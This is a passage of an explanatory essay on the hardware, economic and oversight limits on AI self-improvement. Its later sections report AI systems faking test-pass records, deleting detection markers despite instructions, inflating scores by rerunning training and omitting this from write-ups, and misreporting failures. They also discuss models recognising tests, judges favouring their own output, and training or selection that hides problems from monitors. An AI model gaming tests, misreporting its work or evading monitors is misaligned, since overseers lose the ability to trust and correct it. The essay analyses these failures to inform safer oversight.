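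To illustrate the cap, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that available computing power grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario with a recursive gain of 3, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from one to the other. The effect of hardware then depends on how much computing power exists when the software for human-level AI is ready:

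| Computing power available, relative to what human-level AI needs | Delay to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | None | 11.8 |
| 2 times | None | 15.6 |
| 0.75 times | 1.2 years | 18.4 |

The cap matters more when software improves faster. With a recursive gain of 15, software would need less than six months for the same step, but a company with eight times the computing power needed for human-level AI would still need 12.5 times what it has to reach superintelligence. At 28% growth a year, closing that gap would take ten years. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips, and at that rate it would take about two years. Burtsev chose the hundredfold requirement for illustration, so these dates are no more reliable than the earlier ones.

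In practice the two effects overlap. Besides raising pass-through, more computing power can raise R by making AI more useful to researchers, and it can speed up amplification by shortening the cycle, as Burtsev notes. A severe shortage of computing power would weaken the feedback as well as cap its results, because a system that is too expensive to run can't help with research. A company could lessen the effect on research by keeping its best model for its own researchers, who need far fewer copies than its customers do.

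### Electricity supply and the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than the year before, but only 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

In November 2026 the agency raised its projection of demand in 2030 from 950 TWh to about 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The new figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, so it is a forecast of demand under those policies and not a physical limit.

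The world as a whole can generate this much electricity. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that output from renewables alone will rise by about 1,000 TWh every year until 2030, nearly twice the demand that data centres will add in five years. The difficulty is getting the power to particular sites. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, according to O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026). More than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects, including data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

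AI makes the local problem worse because its data centres are so large. The IEA has identified 93 "AI factories" under construction that will together need around 50 GW, about as much as Great Britain's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers won't build every planned project, but Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) ("IEA: surge in data-centre investment could overwhelm the world's grids") reports that in some of the main growth markets the planned projects would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

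Some developers are trying to avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. The IEA expects this to power 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a site that must never lose power needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so turbines are scarce too. Batteries help with sudden changes in load, which at an AI data centre can exceed half of the site's capacity within a second.

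Existing connections may also have some spare capacity. O'Sullivan reports that the IEA forecasts 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI servers. At full power, this capacity would use about 1,050 TWh a year, twice the projected increase in consumption. The projection therefore implies that new sites will run at roughly half their capacity on average, partly because operators fill them gradually and often request larger connections than they need at first. Filling the sites sooner would add computing power without new lines, if the operators could get the chips.

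### Shortages of chips and memory

AI chips are in short supply as well as grid capacity, so *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) oversimplifies when it calls power grids, and not AI chips, the real bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency's November outlook also lists chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, among the limits on growth.

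A company needs both chips and power, so whichever is scarcer limits how fast it can add computing capacity. The limit could be memory in one place and a missing substation in another. Relieving one shortage may make the other the new limit. Power equipment is also under strain. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise fourfold again by 2027, which will require more transformers and power electronics. Some of this equipment depends on critical inputs from a few producers, notably in China.

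### Why computing power has grown faster than electricity use

Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years is about 16% a year. The stock of AI computing power has been growing far faster:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres (projected) | 16% | 2.1-fold |
| Electricity for AI-focused data centres (projected) | 25% | 3-fold |
| AI computing power, if recent growth continued | 3.3-fold | 390-fold |

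AI's growing share of the electricity explains part of the gap. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, three times as fast as at data centres overall. That still leaves a factor of about 2.2 unexplained for the year. More efficient chips must account for much of it, since each new generation does more calculations per unit of energy. AI chips have also replaced other equipment in ordinary data centres, and some of the gap may be an artefact, because a chip can count towards the stock before anyone switches it on.

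Neither source of growth can continue at this rate for long. AI's share of data-centre electricity can't exceed 100%, and on the IEA's projections it will rise only about 1.5-fold by 2030. If AI's electricity use triples while computing power grows 390-fold, chips must become 130 times as efficient in five years. Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve about a hundredfold within its current paradigm, so the industry would have to achieve all of that improvement by around 2030.

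Such rapid improvement is unlikely. If chips did 35% more work per unit of energy each year, the rate of hardware progress assumed in the earlier calculation of training times, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than 3.3-fold but still fast by the standards of most industries. The IEA's projection could also prove too low. The agency thinks bottlenecks make the most aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, but that investment could relieve them and push demand above its main projection after 2030.

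### AI that helps to design and make chips

AI could relieve some of these limits by improving the hardware, for example through chip design. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. The layouts matched or beat human ones on power use, speed and area, and Google used the method for its next AI chip. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found in 2023 that conventional methods often did as well or better. Google's team replied that Cheng's group had skipped the system's intended training on earlier chips.

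AlphaEvolve later found a way to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google planned to use the new circuit in an upcoming chip. This is a clear case of mutual optimisation, since a language model improved the hardware that later models will run on. But it was a small change to one circuit, and Google has not said how much faster or more efficient it made the chip.

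Faster chip design shortens only part of the hardware cycle. Suppose a chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and install. If AI made design ten times as fast, the cycle would fall from 36 months to about 14, and it could not fall below 12 without faster manufacturing or installation.

AI has so far had a smaller role in chip manufacturing. Nvidia said in 2024 that a generative model had doubled the speed of calculating masks, the patterned plates through which light prints a circuit. This saves computing time, but the calculation is one of many steps, and a factory still needs the same machines. For electricity, the IEA describes AI systems that predict equipment failures and fit more power through existing lines, which could partly make up for slow grid construction. Its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle to using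 more AI.

### Forethought's three loops

Forethought considers what would happen if AI took over all of this work. It distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
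|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The slower loops, chip technology and production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. For chip technology, Forethought relies on historical data in which each doubling of research input went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That figure would be lower if it counted only the input that AI could replace, and it would fall as chips approached physical limits, but Forethought thinks it would probably stay above the one doubling that acceleration requires. For production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so with any improvement in robot design, output would more than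 double unless scarce raw materials offset the gain. Forethought estimates that combining software with chip technology raises the chance of acceleration to about 75%, and that adding production raises it to about 90%. Like the estimate for software alone, these assume full automation and leave out human obstacles.

Full automation will probably take longer for hardware than for software. Much of the chip industry's knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices and doesn't appear in data that AI companies can train on. The work is also more varied, and testing it takes physical experiments. Automating production would require advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

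Forethought's estimates of the room for growth are based on physical limits, so they are much larger than anything now planned. The millionfold gain for chip technology assumes that engineers approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The estimate for production assumes that people capture far more of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought says that using all the energy the sun emits would allow another billionfold increase.

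These ceilings are remote. Running 100,000 times as many data centres at today's efficiency would use about 1,700 times the world's current electricity consumption. At 16% growth a year, reaching that scale would take 80 years. Physical limits therefore do little to constrain the loop in the coming decade, when build times will matter much more.

Two of the three scenarios that Forethought considers fairly plausible include a slow period. In one, software and chip technology are too weak to produce acceleration, so progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until automated production slowly speeds it up. In the other, software progress takes off, slows after about a thousandfold gain, and resumes as the hardware loops catch up, so a long pause would not show that the process had ended.

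### How revenue becomes computing power

Better AI can also bring more computing power without designing a single chip. It earns money, which pays for chips and data, which in turn make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

software loop + training loop + research-compute loop > 1

The software loop's contribution is the ratio from their simpler model. In the training loop, revenue buys training compute and data, which improve models directly. In the research-compute loop, revenue buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If the software loop contributes a little under 0.6, as their rough calibration suggests, the other two would together have to contribute a little over 0.4 for the total to reach 1. Suppose 1% better AI raised revenue by 1%, and 1% more training compute and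 data made AI 0.25% better. The training loop would then contribute 0.25, and research compute would have to contribute about 0.15. Economic feedback could therefore make the whole system accelerate even if software alone could not.

The IEA reports that major AI model providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expected this to rise by 75%, to about $700 billion, in 2026. But much of this spending comes before the revenue that would justify it, and it has become too large for companies to fund on their own. Investors can speed up the loop by paying for data centres early, or stall it if they lose confidence and stop funding them.

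The model assumes that extra income turns into extra computing power one for one, and that a growing company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. The second assumption is reasonable for one company, which can outbid its rivals, but much less so for the whole industry during a shortage. If every company had 50% more to spend and chip prices rose by 25%, each would get only 20% more chips. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but new memory plants, chip factories and power lines take years to build.

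These delays sharply lower Burtsev's limit on growth. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month software cycle, a lead can grow by at most 44% a year, as in the earlier example. If the improvement must first pay for factories and power lines that take five years to build, the limit falls to 3.7% a year. An economic loop can therefore sustain itself and still be too slow to produce a sudden acceleration.

### Could software outrun the hardware limits?

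Better software lets existing chips do more, so a company could keep improving its AI while construction falls behind. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows with the stock of chips, which grows 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year. If growth in the chip stock fell to 1.7-fold, effective compute would grow about fivefold. To restore tenfold growth, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 5.9-fold a year, which is about 60% more doublings a year than now. AI that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would raise efficiency ninefold a year, which would more than compensate.

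The energy needed to run AI has fallen even faster than the energy needed to train it. The IEA finds that better software and chips have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a company with a fixed electricity supply could run ten times as many copies of an equally capable AI researcher after one year and a hundred times as many after two. However, reasoning, video and work by agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Moving to a method that uses a thousand times as much energy would cancel three years of efficiency gains.

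The main objection is that software progress may depend on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms have long improved while computing power kept growing, and that shortages of electricity or capital could end that growth. If algorithmic progress fell from threefold to twofold a year when hardware slowed, effective compute would grow only 3.4-fold a year, about a third of the original rate. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they expected, and methods that work best at large scale would bring smaller gains.

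This objection is stronger if the software loop runs slowly. If AI took over research and the loop accelerated within a year or two, companies would do most of the work on chips they already have or have ordered, and the grid would hardly affect the outcome. A slower loop would depend on data centres, memory plants and power lines that are unfinished or, in some cases, not yet started. Construction delays are therefore a better argument against steady growth at today's pace into the 2030s than against a fast software-driven acceleration before then.

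## Must anyone understand the changes?

A company with plenty of chips and electricity could still be held back because nobody fully understands the models it is trying to improve. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a language model's abilities come from billions of weights that training adjusts automatically. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, therefore calls such models "grown, not built". The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research on this problem, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

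Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers can record every number in the network, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

Some people expect this opacity to slow the loop, because a system can't redesign what it doesn't understand. Others think it hardly matters, because developers can try many changes and keep whatever scores best. Still others think developers should slow the loop anyway, because people shouldn't adopt changes they can't check.

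The last view concerns a limit that people choose, whereas the other two disagree about a technical one. In Burtsev's terms, a technical limit would lower recursive gain, because better AI would help less in finding the next improvement. A rule against unchecked changes would lower pass-through. A company under pressure from rivals can drop such a rule, but it can't remove a technical limit just by deciding to.

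### Can a system improve what it doesn't understand?

The idea that self-improvement requires self-understanding goes back to Yudkowsky's seed AI. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Jiang Zhang, Yuan and Qian Zhang, 2026) gives it a mathematical form, starting from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. A machine that reproduces itself also needs a description of itself to copy from.

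Jiang Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. A system would need an adequate description of its own workings and the ability to use it to simulate itself and choose what to modify. They call this introspection. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in logic, shows that introspection involves no paradox, because a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues find that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have full access to the structure that produces it.

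Jiang Zhang and colleagues also point out that existing loops tend to stall. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

These failures are better evidence that a loop needs outside feedback than that it needs self-understanding. Liu and colleagues note that revision can work when something reliably identifies the errors, and running the code often does that. The proposed threshold applies to a system that rewrites itself completely and alone, but when AI systems improve one another, one can change another and measure the result. AlphaEvolve needed no information about how Gemini represents grammar to speed up the matrix multiplications in Gemini's training.

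The history of the field also counts against the strong form of the claim. Progress sped up as researchers developed the transformer, trained ever larger versions of it and taught them to reason, all without a detailed account of what happens inside the models.

A weaker claim survives, which is that understanding would make improvement more efficient. An engineer who knew why a model loses track of long proofs could repair that fault directly, instead of testing a hundred changes to see which one helps. Opacity would then slow improvement, but better AI might one day remove it, and an AI system good at interpretability could strengthen the loop. However, Jiang Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it is an improvement, so even a completely transparent system would sometimes have to test a change to find out whether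 it helps.

### When the tests can be gamed

Selection by testing works only if a higher score means a better system. An AI system that tries thousands of changes will find some that raise the score without making the system better, even if it doesn't understand itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own program over 80 rounds, is a well-documented example. Its agents had a tool for running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. Its developers found that the underlying model sometimes wrote a fake record of the tests passing without running them. The record stayed in the agent's working text, so the agent went on as if its code worked.

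The developers then gave the system a separate task of reducing these fabrications. They scored each new agent with a program that looked for special markers in the logs, and they told the system not to tamper with the markers. Some agents removed them anyway and scored well, because the program could no longer detect the fabrications they were still making. The fake records had misled only the agent itself, since the benchmark runs its own tests. Removing the markers was worse because it corrupted the score used to judge which agents were better.

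*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a newer case, in which Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

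Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When compared at similar training times, it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods.

Both models nevertheless overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

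Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either would have the same effect on a self-improvement loop. A loop that accepted the write-ups would have adopted a method that did nothing, recorded a gain and built the next experiment on it.

People who favour selection by testing can reply that this is just bad testing. A few more runs of the winning method from scratch, with new random choices, would have exposed the inflated scores. Weco guarded against the same error by trying its agents on benchmarks that had not been used to select them. These are good remedies for known tricks, but in both cases people discovered the tricks by reading code and transcripts, and only then knew which extra test to run. So a loop does not need an explanation of every weight in a network, but someone, or something, must understand the proposed changes well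 enough to notice when a score no longer measures what it should.

### When AI systems judge one another

When agents run thousands of experiments, people don't have time to read every transcript, so companies increasingly have AI models judge other models' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) gives anyone who relies on AI judges reason to worry. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results by the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

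This preference can waste improvements that the loop has already found. Suppose an AI judge must choose between a human idea that would make training 3% more efficient and its own idea, which would add 1%. A judge that picks the better idea 80% of the time gets an average gain of 2.6%, while one that picks its own idea 70% of the time gets 1.6%, over a third less. The judge's scores would not reveal the loss, because the judge would have rated the worse idea higher.

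Models can also misjudge their own results in simpler ways. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A second model with the same habits might have accepted that conclusion.

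It is unclear how common such favouritism is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, models may have rated their own output higher partly because it was better. That can't explain Epoch AI's finding, since the human work was better. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which Claude and Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or no one. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label, and both slightly preferred code that they thought a person had written.

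These results are compatible. A judge could ignore labels and still favour its own work because it gives high scores to the style it writes in, misses the errors it tends to make or accepts the arguments it tends to use. Hiding the author's name would not remove this bias.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could strengthen it. The article also warns of "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models trained on its own output or that of a closely related model. In mutual optimisation, a model that writes another's training data and then grades the result may reward the second model for resembling it.

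Anthropic has shown one way to check for such bias. In its test of research judgement, a Claude judge often preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's, but the test used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge was clearly not favouring Claude regardless of quality. It could still have a smaller bias, which Anthropic could estimate by having experts judge a sample of the same moments.

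### Small errors over many cycles

Even an excellent system of tests and judges will let some faults through. If 1% of accepted changes carry an undetected fault, and the faults are independent of one another, the chance that a sequence of n changes contains at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 changes this is about 63%. The chance falls if reviewers catch more faults, but longer sequences bring it back up:

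| Accepted changes with an undetected fault | Chance of at least one in 10 changes | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.67% (another check catches a third) | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% (another check catches nine in ten) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of letting any fault through below 5% over 100 changes, a company could let one through in only about one change in 2,000. If the loop makes ten times as many changes, the fault rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same level of safety.

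The calculation doesn't measure how serious the faults are. Every large program contains faults, and most are harmless or easy to reverse. A kernel that gives wrong answers will probably cause a visible failure sooner or later. A fault that enters a model's weights through its training data is harder to recover from, because engineers can't simply delete it and the model may pass it on when it generates data for its successor.

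Faults in the evaluator are worse still, because they make later faults more likely. Suppose that halfway through a sequence of 100 changes, a bad update to the evaluator doubles the rate of undetected faults from 1% to 2% per change. The chance of at least one undetected fault across the sequence rises from 63% to 78%, and the rate stays at 2% until someone repairs the evaluator. Liu and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in this way when a loop changes the wrong component or relies on poor feedback.

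Anthropic raises the same concern about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. It says that the rare cases in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also describes the opposite possibility, that well-aligned models would find better safety methods than people have, or would halt development if they found none. There is little evidence on which is more likely, because no model has designed its own successor. The arithmetic shows only that a low fault rate per change doesn't ensure safety if nothing removes the faults that get through.

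### How far people can see inside

Interpretability could help by finding faults that tests miss, but two leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Both teams have thus concluded that a complete account won't come soon enough to be their main goal. Companies are already improving their models without one, so the loop can continue without full understanding.

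Partial tools are making faster progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. It uses two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers recorded inside the model and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity.

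Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, a loop that selects for good test behaviour may simply produce models that are better at recognising tests.

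However, the descriptions may not be true, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Reading a model's written reasoning, an older and simpler method, is becoming less useful. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Lindsey reports that this is already happening. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning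 less monitorable than its predecessor's.

Training can also accidentally hide a problem from supervisors. Suppose a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and by mistake the penalty also covers the model's written reasoning. The model might then learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Supervisors who relied on the written reasoning could conclude that the penalty had worked, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before. This is a reason to penalise a model's actions but not its written reasoning.

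An automated loop could make the same mistake without any such accident. If it selects models partly because a monitor finds few problems in them, it will favour both models that have fewer problems and models whose problems the monitor can't see, because the score doesn't distinguish between them. A company can reduce the danger by keeping some monitors out of training and selection and using them only for final checks. But if it keeps rejecting models after those checks and trying again, the checks gradually become part of the selection too.

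### How fast people can review

Human review can catch faults that automated tests miss, but people read slowly. Anthropic says that review has already become a bottleneck as its staff and models produce more code. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who can each check ten changes a day. They can keep up with agents that write 150 changes a day, but beyond 200, extra changes only lengthen the queue. Pass-through for additional coding ability then falls to zero, even if every change in the queue is good.

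AI can help with this work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran it on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Highly skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and the figure doesn't include false alarms, which take up people's time. A bug that brings down a website is also easier to recognise than a flaw in an experiment that makes a useless method look good.

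AI may be most useful for deciding which changes people should read. Imagine that agents write 1,000 changes a day, of which 20 are faulty, and that people catch 90% of the faults in whatever they check. Reading everything would take 100 reviewers and leave two faults. If an AI system instead picked out the 200 riskiest changes, and these included 18 of the 20 faulty ones, the original 20 reviewers could get all 1,000 changes through review, five times as many as they could read themselves. About four faults would remain, twice as many as with full human review.

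That result depends on the AI reviewer noticing what the AI author overlooked. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but could still miss nearly 10% if one is a copy of the other. Using models from different companies should help, though probably less if they trained on each other's output. Companies can estimate how much the reviewers miss by planting faults and counting how many they find. But planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, particularly if the same kind of model as the reviewers invented them.

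A computer can review some changes without relying on anyone's judgement. It can check a formal proof step by step, or compare a new kernel's answers with the old one's. These parts of the loop could run very quickly without people. There is no specification a computer could use to check whether a research plan is better or a model is more trustworthy, so reviewing those changes is likely to remain slow.

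Companies could refuse to adopt changes until people had checked them, but competition makes this voluntary limit hard to keep. Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of leading AI models so that safety research can catch up. But it says that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front, and that several companies in different countries would have to verify that the others were holding back too. Training runs are easy to hide, and skipped reviews would presumably be even easier to hide.

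Companies have some selfish reasons to review changes carefully. A serious failure can delay a company's work more than review does, as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning showed. If extra review prevented one such pause a year, it could add up to two weeks of delay a year without slowing the company overall. Companies have much less selfish reason to look for a fault that breaks nothing and passes unnoticed into the next model.
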